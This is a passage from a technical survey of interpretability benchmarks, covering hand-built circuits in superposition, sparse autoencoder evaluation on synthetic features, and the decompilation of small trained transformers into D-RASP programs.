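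Later benchmarks, such as Tan and colleagues' enlarged InterpBench, still have only one program per network. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also uses one program per network. It labels the roles of 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits, about two per circuit.

### Circuits placed by formula

One can calculate the weights of a network that follows many circuits instead of training it. Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel proposed a way to do this in Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* (2024). They treated each circuit as a small network, gave it a random subspace of a large network's residual stream, and represented each of its neurons by several of the large network's neurons. They concluded that the number of small networks that fit grows with the large network's number of weights, not its number of neurons. Some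 of the mathematics was wrong, and the noise in their construction grows too fast from layer to layer, but the conclusion still stands. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) presents a corrected version, which leaves out the residual stream for simplicity.

The corrected version starts with T small circuits, each an MLP with d neurons per layer. The large network is an MLP with the same number of layers and D neurons in each. D is smaller than Td, so the circuits can't all have neurons of their own. At most z circuits are active on any input, and all neurons of an inactive circuit are at zero. The weights then come from five steps:

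1. Divide each layer of the large network into d blocks of D/d neurons. Block 1 is for the first neuron of every circuit, block 2 for the second neuron, and so on, so neurons of the same circuit never overlap.
2. Within each block, assign S neurons to every circuit as copies of its neuron. Any two circuits may have at most one of these neurons in common.
3. Shuffle the assignments from layer to layer, so that the same circuits don't keep interfering with each other.
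4. For each circuit t, write down a matrix Rₜ that averages the S copies of each neuron in the previous layer, and a matrix Eₜ that copies each result to S neurons in the next.
5. Add up the circuits to get the weights of the large network, W = Σₜ Eₜ wₜ Rₜ, where wₜ is the circuit's own weight matrix. (Activations are column vectors here, so Rₜ acts first and Eₜ last.)

A small example shows how circuits can outnumber neurons. Suppose a block of nine neurons forms a three-by-three grid and each circuit uses S = 3 of them. The three rows, three columns and six diagonals (which wrap around at the edges) give 12 sets of three, any two of which share at most one neuron. The nine neurons can therefore support 12 circuits, one per set. If one circuit writes a 1 to its three neurons, a circuit that shares one of them reads 1/3 instead of 0. A larger S would reduce this interference but leave room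 for fewer circuits.

### How the error grows

When a circuit is active, each circuit that shares a neuron with it receives 1/S of that neuron's value. Within a block, a given pair of circuits shares a neuron with probability about S²d/D. For activations of length one, the mean squared error from one active circuit is therefore (1/S²) × (S²d/D) = d/D. With z active circuits, an inactive circuit receives a mean squared error of about zd/D.

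The noise can return to the active circuits in the next layer. Turning a circuit off sets its activations to zero but leaves its weights in the network, so the noise it has picked up passes through those weights. A share d/D of it then reaches each active circuit. With about T inactive circuits, this adds up to

T × (d/D) × (zd/D) = zTd²/D²

per layer, from the second layer onwards. After l layers, the mean squared error in an active circuit is about (l − 1)zTd²/D². It is proportional to the number of circuits active at once.

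This estimate depends on the ReLU to limit the spread of noise. If every neuron passed noise on, the error would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, which is more than 1 whenever the circuits together have more neurons than the network. The construction therefore requires that small inputs leave inactive circuits off. A neuron that serves only inactive circuits then stays at zero, so noise can pass only through neurons used by active circuits. A network with one layer of computation doesn't need this protection, so experiments on such networks can miss the main source of error.

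For the average error to be small, zTd²/D² must be small. Keeping every circuit accurate on every input is harder and requires z²Td² log(T)/D² to be small. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the capacity is therefore

T ≈ D²/(z²d²).

Allowing twice as many circuits to be active at once cuts the capacity to a quarter. The circuits can't have more weights in total than the network that contains them, and each circuit has d² weights per layer while the network has D². By contrast, the number of features a layer can merely store grows exponentially with D.

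Results for logical circuits also put the capacity for computation far below this. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a network of width d can emulate sparse Boolean circuits of width about d^1.5, even very deep ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reports that Adler and Shavit reach a nearly quadratic capacity by applying a threshold after every stage.

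A single layer can do much more if each output has its own neuron. *The Ball and the Box* calculates the width needed to read the logical AND of every pair of m features when k are active. If k is very small compared with m, this width is between 2k log m and 16k log m, depending on how one sets the thresholds and measures errors. Keeping the expected number of errors near zero can take more width than making it very likely that all outputs are right, because rare inputs produce many errors at once.

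### 557 rotations in 1,000 neurons

*Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tests the construction with hand-coded weights. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle at every layer if its switch α is 1, and outputs zero if α is 0. It has four neurons per layer, two for the vector and two for the switch. The switch is updated by

α → ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5),

which gives 0 whenever α is below 0.25 and 1 whenever it is above 0.75. Small errors in the switch therefore disappear. (The post prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would turn a 1 into −1.) The construction also needed some adjustment, because it had assumed that different circuits have uncorrelated weights, and these circuits all handle their switches in the same way.

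The large network has 1,000 neurons per layer, enough for 250 circuits without sharing. It contains 557 circuits, with S = 6 copies of each circuit neuron. Each neuron in the large network therefore serves about 13 circuits, and within a block each circuit shares neurons with about 74 others. The results cover five successive rotations. A circuit counts as working if its error is smaller than that of always guessing the average vector, which is a lenient criterion.

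| Circuits active at once | Rotations for which the average circuit works | Rotations for which all 557 circuits work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

For one active circuit, zTd²/D² is only 0.009. This estimate leaves out constants, such as the squared length of the activations, which averages about 5.5 at the start. But the mean squared error also grew faster than linearly with depth. Once the error in an inactive circuit's switch exceeds 0.25, the switch no longer removes all of it. Neurons that should be off then turn on and let more noise through, which turns on more neurons, a process that *Rotations in Superposition* compares to a seizure.

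Without its constants and logarithms, the capacity formula would allow 62,500 circuits here when one is active, over a hundred times as many as the network struggled with. In a reply below the post, one of its authors says the framework works when Td²/D² is below 0.004. For this network that means fewer than 250 circuits, which would fit without sharing neurons. If the same limit held for a network with 10,000 neurons per layer, it could contain 25,000 circuits of this size, ten times as many as without sharing. Computing in superposition may therefore help only in much wider networks than this one.

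*Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a different, noise-free construction for the special case where only one circuit is active. It would suit a network that runs one program at a time, but it couldn't show how well an interpretability method works under interference.

### Known interference or realistic weights

| | Networks of Anders and Garriga-Alonso | Rotation network |
|---|---|---|
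| Origin of the weights | Gradient descent | A formula |
| Circuits | Combinations of four tasks | 557 rotations |
| Attention | Yes | None |
| What is known | Which head or MLP layer performs each step | Every direction, weight and overlap |
| Neurons shared between circuits | Not tested | All, by about 13 circuits each |

The rotation network would be the better test of whether a method can separate overlapping features, because one can calculate how much of the error in any readout comes from each of the other circuits. For the trained networks, the ground truth is only which layer computes a variable, so there is no list of directions to compare with an SAE's.

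The constructed network could also expose a limit of SAEs that has nothing to do with interference. A rotating vector can point anywhere in its plane. An SAE might cover the plane with many directions, each active over a small range of angles, but none of them would be the variable the circuit uses. Bushnaq and Mendel point out that only a few circuits may be active at once even if the representations inside each circuit are neither sparse nor linear. They also note that the large network's weights are a sum of parts, one for each circuit, and suggest looking for such parts directly in trained networks.

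Training probably doesn't produce anything like this construction. Bushnaq and Mendel designed it to be easy to prove things about, and they don't expect real networks to work exactly this way. *Compressed Computation* (2025) observes that such constructions generally rely on sparse weights, but reports dense circuits in a small network trained to compute logical ANDs. Depth may explain some of the difference. In preliminary experiments described in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, toy models with one layer of computation connected each circuit to a small number of neurons only when their inputs were noisy, as they would be in a later layer of a deeper network.

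Language models may also be far from the theoretical limit. Bushnaq reports very early results from splitting the weights of GPT-2 Small into independent parts. The number of simple parts rarely exceeded the number of neurons in a layer. Many facts that look separate could share a circuit. For example, the location of the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France are both "Paris", so a model may not need a separate lookup for each. If this is right, a network packed with as many unrelated circuits as possible would be unrealistic even if its weights looked natural.

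### Compiling into shared dimensions

Bushnaq and Mendel hoped someone would use their framework to write a more sophisticated version of Tracr that would place circuits in superposition and provide a more realistic benchmark. No compiler published in 2025 or 2026 appears to do this. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* still describes compilation as requiring orthogonal variables. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) gives a construction for programs in C-RASP, a relative of RASP, that needs two dimensions per variable plus a constant. It mentions that nearly orthogonal directions might need fewer dimensions, but does not work this out. The rotation network comes closest, although its circuits are not compiled from programs.

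A superposed version of Tracr would first need a way to turn programs off, because dimensions such as the counting program's token and index dimensions are active on every input. Each program would need a switch like α and variables that stay at zero until the switch is on. Thresholds can remove noise from variables that are always 0 or 1, but not from frac_prevs, whose correct value may be 1/3 or 1/2.

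Attention is probably harder. Bushnaq and Mendel expected the construction to extend to transformers, but they were still working on error bounds for attention when they published it. With Tracr's large default multiplier for attention scores, even slight interference would distort the attention weights. A lower multiplier would make the heads less sensitive to interference, but would also give more weight to positions the program didn't select.

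## Dictionary learning scored against known features

Most tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on known features use synthetic data instead of activations from a network. Researchers draw random directions, add up a few at a time, and train an SAE on the sums. Because they know the directions, they can check how many the SAE finds.

### Scoring a learned dictionary

An SAE's directions come in no particular order, so scoring starts by pairing them with the true ones. The simplest score takes each true direction uᵢ, looks up the learned direction rⱼ with the highest cosine similarity, and averages these similarities over all N true directions:

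MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, rⱼ).

This mean max cosine similarity is 1 for a perfect dictionary, but a useless dictionary doesn't score 0. Suppose the true directions form the pentagon described earlier, and an SAE learns the same pentagon rotated by 36 degrees. Every true vector then lies halfway between two learned ones, the worst possible position, and the score is still 0.81. A random dictionary's score falls as the number of dimensions grows and rises with the number of learned directions. It is about 0.24 for 8,192 directions in 256 dimensions.

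MMCS can also count one learned direction as the match for several true ones. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this by searching for the best one-to-one matching before averaging.

An SAE may learn the right direction for a feature but still detect the feature at the wrong times. A latent is one entry of the SAE's code together with its direction, and we can treat each latent as a detector for the feature it matches. Precision is the share of the latent's activations at which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences at which the latent is active. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.

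Researchers can also check a latent's causal effect by setting it to zero, passing the changed activation to the next layer, and seeing whether the output changes as it would if the feature had been absent. This check requires a network, so purely synthetic data allow only the first two.

### Perfect reconstruction from a wrong dictionary

Suppose feature A has direction (1, 0), feature B has direction (0, 1), and B occurs only with A. For instance, A could be "starts with S" and B could be "is the word *short*". The correct dictionary consists of these two directions. A wrong dictionary keeps (1, 0) but replaces (0, 1) with (1, 1)/√2, and its encoder computes c₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and c₂ = ReLU(√2 x₂).

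| Active features | Activation | Code, correct dictionary | Code, wrong dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| A and B | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, but in the last row the sparsity penalty is 2α for the correct dictionary and 1.41α for the wrong one, so the wrong dictionary has the lower loss.

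The three checks detect different parts of the error. The MMCS is 0.85, because A has a perfect match and B's best match has a cosine of 0.71. If A is present in 25% of inputs and B in 5%, the first latent misses A in a fifth of the inputs that contain it and has an F1 score of 0.89. The second latent has a perfect F1 score for B, but its direction is 45 degrees off and its causal effect is wrong, since setting it to zero removes A along with B.

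Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this error "feature absorption" and produced it in an experiment with these frequencies. They trained an SAE with four latents on four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE found all four. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE learned the wrong dictionary described above for that pair but still found the other two.

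They then found the same pattern in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent was active on most words that start with S, but on "short" a second latent, specific to that word, was active instead. Setting this second latent to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter, and the effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction.

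The features in the toy experiment were orthogonal, so absorption doesn't require superposition. An SAE could make this mistake even on an uncompressed Tracr model.

### The first experiments

MMCS comes from *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 interim report from the AI company Conjecture. The researchers generated data with twice as many features as dimensions, made some features more frequent than others, and correlated their activity. A plain SAE with the basic sparsity penalty recovered nearly all the true features, even with up to eight times as many latents as features. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought an SAE might well find directions that reconstruct the data but have little to do with the true features.

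The SAE found the right directions with penalty weights between about 0.03 and 0.3. With a lower weight, it could still reconstruct the data well, but its directions were wrong. Conjecture therefore looked for signs of the right settings that could be checked without knowing the true features. One was agreement between SAEs of different sizes, on the argument that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. On the MLP activations of a small language model, the results differed enough from those on toy data that Conjecture called for more experiments.

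Other researchers soon repeated the work on a transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream. Far more than 32 directions recurred in dictionaries of different sizes. The similarities between directions in different dictionaries fell into two groups, with some directions matching closely and others no more similar than random directions. Larger dictionaries contained more recurring directions, but the number of unmatched directions grew faster.

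Recurrence is weaker evidence than Conjecture suggests. In the example with A and B, the wrong dictionary has the lower loss whatever the starting point, so two SAEs could easily learn the same wrong direction.

### Known vectors in a small language model

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built known directions into a language model. Their transformer has five layers, eight attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and they trained it on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but at each position a gate keeps only the K = 8 largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The layer's output is therefore

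y = Σ aᵢvᵢ,

where the sum runs over the eight active neurons, aᵢ is a neuron's activation, and vᵢ is its vector of outgoing weights. For this layer, the assumption behind SAEs is therefore true by construction.

The gate also made the neurons easier to understand. Given only a short description of a neuron, a language model was 87% accurate at distinguishing inputs that activate it from inputs that don't. The accuracy was 61% for an ordinary transformer with the same loss, and guessing gives 50%.

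Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina compared SAEs with transcoders on the middle layer. An SAE receives the layer's output and reconstructs it. A transcoder receives the layer's input and predicts the output, so it has to learn both the directions and when each is active. In the main comparison, both had 8,192 latents and kept eight active, the same number that are active in the layer itself. They also tried other values of K and two other types of sparsity. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, and Matryoshka requires smaller sets of latents nested within the dictionary to reconstruct the output on their own.

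| Sparsity | Error, transcoder | Error, SAE | MMCS, transcoder | MMCS, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 8 | 0.0094 | 0.0358 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| K = 4 | 0.0237 | 0.0681 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| K = 16 | 0.0068 | 0.0247 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, K = 8 | 0.0099 | 0.0451 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, K = 8 | 0.0361 | 0.0528 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The errors are normalized squared errors, and MMCS compares the true vectors vᵢ with the learned output directions. In the main comparison, the transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower and its MMCS was 52.6% higher. It recovered the neurons' incoming weights less well, with an MMCS of 0.564.

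Neither result is close to full recovery. The transcoder's average cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, and the SAE's 0.464 to 62 degrees. These averages could also arise if each method found some vectors exactly and matched the others only at the chance level of 0.24. In that case, the transcoder would have found about 62% of the vectors and the SAE about 30%.

The transcoder with K = 4 and the SAE with K = 16 had almost the same error, 0.024 and 0.025, but similarities of 0.661 and 0.469, so lower error alone doesn't explain the transcoder's lead. The similarity also depends a great deal on the task the dictionary was trained on. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina think an SAE can reconstruct outputs using directions that are convenient but unrelated to the mechanism, whereas a transcoder has to reproduce the layer's behaviour and is less free to use such directions.

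The transcoder has the same form as the layer it imitates, so one could object that training it amounts to relearning a network of known architecture. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina reply that the transcoder still wins in the other rows of the table, which use a different gate. That answers only part of the objection, because in every row the transcoder, like the sparse layer, takes a weighted sum of the inputs, keeps a few results and adds up their output vectors. The MLP layers of ordinary language models have no gate that keeps only a few results, so the transcoder's lead may be smaller there.

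The researchers cite the model's size and training data as limitations. Its neurons respond to surface patterns in the text, the states of characters, and the conventions of children's stories. The model is too small for abstract reasoning, world knowledge or long-range dependencies. The comparison also covers only the output of a single MLP layer. A residual stream is harder to decompose because it adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, including attention layers, for which this model has no known directions.

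In a second experiment, they compressed the same MLP layer by training an ordinary one with 1,024 neurons to imitate it. An SAE is meant to do the reverse. Each original neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 new ones, and each new neuron mixed about 150 original ones. Original neurons that were often active together tended to be mixed into the same new neurons. A new neuron's weights resembled the weighted average of the weights of the original neurons it mixed, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled neurons. Compressing Tracr models changed only how variables were stored, whereas this compression forced a layer to compute in superposition, and its underlying features are known. The compressed layer would be a good test for dictionary learning, but the comparison of SAEs and transcoders used only the original, sparse layer.

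### Correlated features and the wrong sparsity

Surprisingly, an SAE reached only 0.464 on data that fit its assumptions exactly. Experiments on simpler data suggest that correlations between features could be part of the reason.

Most current SAEs fix or tune the average number of latents active on an input, called L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested what happens when L0 differs from the true number of active features. Their smallest experiment used five orthogonal features, each present 40% of the time, so two were active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned the correct directions. They then started an SAE at the correct directions but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved it away from those directions, and the latents for the other four features each took on a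 component of the first.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose a latent for feature A is active, and feature B is also present with probability q but can't have a latent of its own because the limit is used up. If the latent's direction includes t times the direction of B, the expected squared error from B is

q(1 − t)² + (1 − q)t².

This error is lowest at t = q, where it is q(1 − q) instead of q. For q = 0.4, including some of B reduces the error from 0.4 to 0.24. Most SAEs also add a constant vector, the decoder bias, to every reconstruction. If the bias already contains B's average value p, the best component is q − p, which is negative when B is less common with A than it is overall. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the correlations negative, the latents took on negative components. They suggest that a latent for French poetry might in this way contain a nonsensical negative amount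 of Harry Potter.

In a larger experiment with 50 orthogonal features, 11 of them active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. Researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, so they would reject the correct dictionary here. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error.

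Setting L0 too high also led to mixed directions, but many latents remained correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent. SAEs that started with a high L0 and gradually came down to 11 still learned the correct features, while those that started too low never fully recovered. In these toy models, the learned directions overlapped least at the correct L0, so measuring overlap is a way to look for the correct L0 without knowing the features.

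Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features makes a similar mistake. It merges correlated features, and the problem gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. The reconstruction error causes this merging, while the sparsity penalty causes absorption, so adjusting the penalty can't be expected to fix both.

### Larger synthetic tests

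Conjecture's data had only twice as many features as dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 directions active on average. They tested four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

When all features were equally frequent, three of the four types failed almost completely to recover the directions. They explained about 67% of the variance, but BatchTopK, for example, matched only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps exactly 20 latents active on every input, recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the data contained enough information to find them.

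In the second setting, the most frequent features occurred in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Recovery looks better if features are weighted by how often they occur, because the most frequent 7% to 9% account for 50% to 59% of all activations here, and the most frequent 43% for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore describe much of what happens on a typical input and still miss most of the features, including any rare one that someone is looking for.

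These conditions are harsh. When 20 features share 100 dimensions, the √(k/d) estimate used earlier gives interference of about 0.45 for a readout along a true direction, compared with about 0.18 in the sparse transformer.

*SynthSAEBench* comes closer to a language model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. Most of them belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only when a more general one, such as "dog", is active too. Features are also randomly correlated, and frequent ones are active up to 40% of the time. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models are thought to have fewer latents than the model has features.

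Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 score of about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained with the correct labels separately for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, reached 0.974. The features were therefore easy to read from the activations with labels but harder to find without them. Stronger correlations slightly lowered the SAEs' F1 scores but improved their reconstructions.

Matching pursuit is the benchmark's clearest example of how good reconstruction can mislead. The method chooses one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next. It reconstructed the data best but scored poorly on directions and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved further and its directions got worse. They conclude that it uses chance overlaps between directions to fit the data.

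Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also argue that the bottleneck lies in SAEs and how researchers train them, because the SAEs fall short even though every feature in the benchmark is a direction. The results support this for the synthetic features, but they don't show that features in language models are directions too. SAEs for language models may therefore be limited both by their own flaws and by features that aren't directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate, so the benchmark's settings are guesses. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same synthetic features to check whether scores computed without ground truth rise and fall with how well SAEs recover the true features.

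### Which program variables could an SAE find?

Lindner and colleagues describe their compression as learning the projection W from a hypothetical disentangled model, in which every feature has its own dimension, to the observed model. An SAE is meant to undo such a projection. In a compressed Tracr model, one could compute the MMCS between the rows of W and an SAE's directions.

Nobody appears to have published this test. Bereska and colleagues trained SAEs on compressed Tracr models, but only to count effective features. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, trained SAEs on the outputs of attention heads to identify which heads belong to a circuit. They included uncompressed Tracr models, among them the counting program, but did not try to recover variables either. We can therefore only infer from the toy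 experiments what an SAE would find in the counting program.

The constant, called "one", would probably have no latent, because the decoder bias can represent it without any sparsity penalty.

Categorical variables suit an SAE better because each value is active at only some positions, but the bias would also absorb part of them. The five indices are equally frequent, so their average is 0.2 in each of the five dimensions. If the bias contains this average, the rest of each index vector has length 0.89 instead of 1, which lowers the penalty. The learned direction would then have a cosine of 0.89 with the true one. This is easy to correct by subtracting the average from the true directions before comparing them with the learned ones.

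A worse problem is that every position has both a letter and an index. If their directions are orthogonal, a single latent for "a at position 2" has a penalty of 1.41α, while separate latents for the letter and the index have a total penalty of 2α. An SAE with 16 latents for the combinations of four letters and four positions would therefore have a lower loss than one with eight latents for the separate values. In a language model, most pairs of features occur together too rarely to be worth their own latent.

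The numerical variable frac_prevs is a poor fit for dictionary learning because it isn't sparse. If the four letters are equally likely, its value in a long sequence stays close to 1/4. The bias could represent this typical value, and the SAE would then need two latents pointing in opposite directions, one for higher values and one for lower ones, so a single program variable would appear as two features. An F1 score would be of little use for evaluating them because it measures how well a latent detects whether a feature is present, not how well it tracks the size of frac_prevs.

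An SAE trained on activations after the first MLP layer would probably merge is_x and tokens:x, because the two are identical there and one latent along their sum would have a lower penalty than two. If the training data also included activations from before that layer, tokens:x would sometimes appear without is_x, but never the reverse. A and B follow the same pattern in the example above, so one would expect absorption.

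The counting program is also so small that an SAE could succeed without finding any variable. At position t, counting from 1, there are four possible letters and t possible counts of x for each, so four-letter sequences produce only 4 + 8 + 12 + 16 = 40 different vectors in the final residual stream. An SAE with 40 latents could assign one to each vector and reconstruct them all perfectly with only one latent active at a time. A fair test of an SAE needs a compiled model with far more variables, most of them inactive at any given position.

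## Recovering programs from small trained transformers

A transformer's weights already contain the directions for tokens and positions, so there is no need to find them from activations alone, as a sparse autoencoder must. Each row of the embedding matrix is one token's direction, and GPT-2-style models have a second matrix with one row per position. Huang and colleagues use these two matrices to turn ordinarily trained transformers into programs. Their method needs no dictionary learning and, unlike Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler, no training on compiled models.

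The programs are written in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP). Its selectors hold real-valued scores instead of true or false, and its aggregate operation applies a softmax to them, as an attention head does. Every program starts from two variables, token and pos, both in the categorical encoding. An extra operation, project, turns a variable into scores for the next token.

### One attention score, rewritten

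Let tᵢ be the vector with a 1 for the token at position i and zeros elsewhere, and let pᵢ be the same for the position itself. If E and P are the two embedding matrices, the residual vector at the start is xᵢ = tᵢE + pᵢP. The score that a first-layer head gives to position j, looking from position i, is xᵢ W_QK xⱼᵀ. Multiplying this out gives four terms:

tᵢ(E W_QK Eᵀ)tⱼᵀ + tᵢ(E W_QK Pᵀ)pⱼᵀ + pᵢ(P W_QK Eᵀ)tⱼᵀ + pᵢ(P W_QK Pᵀ)pⱼᵀ.

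Each bracket is a table of numbers that can be calculated from the weights. With V tokens and T positions, the first table is V × V and the last is T × T. The width of the residual stream, d, appears only inside the products, so it doesn't affect the number or size of the tables. Because tᵢ and tⱼ each contain a single 1, the first term looks up one entry, the score for that pair of tokens.

Unlike Baker's meta-model, this method is protected against overlapping directions and rotations of the stream. The table includes any interference between two tokens as an ordinary entry, so reading it doesn't require separating their directions. A rotation cancels in every product, so it changes nothing except through its effect on layer norm.

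The same method works in later layers, as long as attention has only moved information between positions. A head that copies tokens adds a weighted average of the vectors tⱼ, multiplied by E W_OV. The average is a new variable with one dimension per vocabulary token, and the rows of E W_OV are its directions in the stream. In general, if variables u and v enter the stream through the matrices C_u and C_v, a later head compares them using the table C_u W_QK C_vᵀ.

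MLP layers and layer norm complicate this. An MLP's output is a nonlinear function of the whole residual stream, so it starts out as a width-d vector with unnamed dimensions. Layer norm divides each residual vector by its standard deviation, which varies with the input and so can't be part of a fixed table. Huang and colleagues replace this division with multiplication by a learned constant. They prove that if the replacement leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, an exactly equivalent D-RASP program exists.

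### From 16 million lines to three

The exact program is far too long to read. It has a separate variable for every path information can take through the model, and each head needs a select line for every pair of variables it can compare. For a model with four layers and four heads per layer, Huang and colleagues give a length of 16,201,616 lines, assuming each MLP has been replaced by separate functions of its individual inputs. With the MLPs intact, their formula gives 331,700 lines. Neither number depends on the width of the residual stream.

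Huang and colleagues prune this program without ever writing it out. They first cut connections between whole heads and MLPs, then the individual paths that remain, and finally single select lines. Gradient descent decides which connections to cut, using a loss that adds the number of remaining connections to the difference between the pruned and original models' outputs. A cut connection supplies a learned constant, the same for every input and position, so it carries no information. Different weightings of the two terms in the loss produce programs of different lengths.

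The last step is to replace tables and MLPs with primitives from a library. A table might become "k==q", which matches identical values, or "k==q-1", which selects the previous position. An MLP might become an operation that leaves its input unchanged, or one that keeps only the largest entry. In the published programs, primitives replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the MLP operations. Someone has to interpret the rest from heatmaps and sample inputs.

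Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if a pruned program agrees with the model on at least 90% of inputs, and they choose the shortest such program. The program has to agree at every position that counts, so this standard is fairly loose for a task with a one-token answer but strict for tasks with long outputs. If a task requires 100 output tokens and errors are independent, 90% agreement on whole outputs requires about 99.9% agreement on single tokens.

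The 16-million-line example is a model that finds the most frequent letter in a string. It shrank to three lines, shown here without the special treatment of markers:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line attends equally to all positions so far, which gives each letter's share of the string, just as frac_prevs does for x. The second line uses these shares as scores, so the most frequent letter scores highest. A model trained on the same task with only one layer yielded the same program.

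### Which models had a recoverable program

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150. They expected to find programs only in models that generalise to longer inputs, because Zhou and colleagues had conjectured that transformers generalise this way on tasks with a short RASP program. A rule such as "copy the token that followed this one last time" is the same at every length, but a solution that relies on particular lengths will fail on new ones.

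For each task they trained models with 108 combinations of settings and kept the one that generalised best. If it was at least 90% accurate on lengths from 101 to 150, it counts as generalising:

| | Algorithmic tasks | Formal languages |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised, program found | 8 | 9 |
| Generalised, no program found | 0 | 5 |
| Did not generalise, program found | 0 | 0 |
| Did not generalise, no program found | 3 | 3 |

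The eight algorithmic tasks in the first row include sorting, counting from one number to another, and copying a list without repeated tokens. The three failures were copying strings with many repetitions, binary addition, and parity (deciding whether the number of 1s is even).

For the formal languages, the model reads a string and predicts at each step which symbols may come next. Some of the nine successes are easy. In three of the languages, the correct prediction depends at most on the current symbol, and the programs use no attention.

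A more interesting language consists of balanced brackets nested at most four deep. The program averages over all positions so far to get the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. An MLP then allows another opening bracket if the share of opening brackets exceeds the share of closing brackets by less than four times the start marker's share. Since the start marker occurs exactly once, its share equals the contribution of a single bracket, so the model can compare counts even though attention only gives it averages.

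Results from different random seeds show a looser link between generalisation and recoverable programs. Huang and colleagues trained ten models for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. Of the 80 models, 56 generalised and 56 had recoverable programs, but the two groups were not identical. None of the ten models generalised on a task with three interleaved majority votes, yet two had recoverable programs. All ten generalised on copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, but only seven had recoverable programs.

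Part of the link also comes from how they measured agreement. They compared program and model on lengths up to 150, so a model that behaves erratically on long inputs is hard to match even if it follows a simple rule on short ones. To check this, they took six models that were nearly perfect on the training lengths but poor on the longest inputs, and compared program and model only on lengths up to 50. Three of the six could then be pruned successfully with linear layer norm. Agreement for the other three was still close to zero, so at least some models that fail on long inputs seem to use a complicated method on short ones too.

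In the seed experiment, the ten models for the most-frequent-letter task had seven different circuits after pruning, but all had the same program, because a program doesn't specify which head performs each step.

### Sorting without target positions

The sorting model has one layer with one head. It reads a list and then writes the sorted version one token at a time. Its program has five lines:

```
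s1 = select(q=token, k=token, op=(a))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The table (a) in the first line has an entry for every pair of tokens. The entries are largest where the key is slightly larger than the query, and they fall off as the key gets larger. Each token therefore attends mostly to the next larger number in the list. The separator at the end of the list attends to the smallest number. For the list 10, 15, 4, 9, this gives:

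| Last token read | Larger numbers in the list | Main target of attention | Next output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | (does not apply) | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 9, 10, 15 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 10, 15 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | None | Spread out | End marker |

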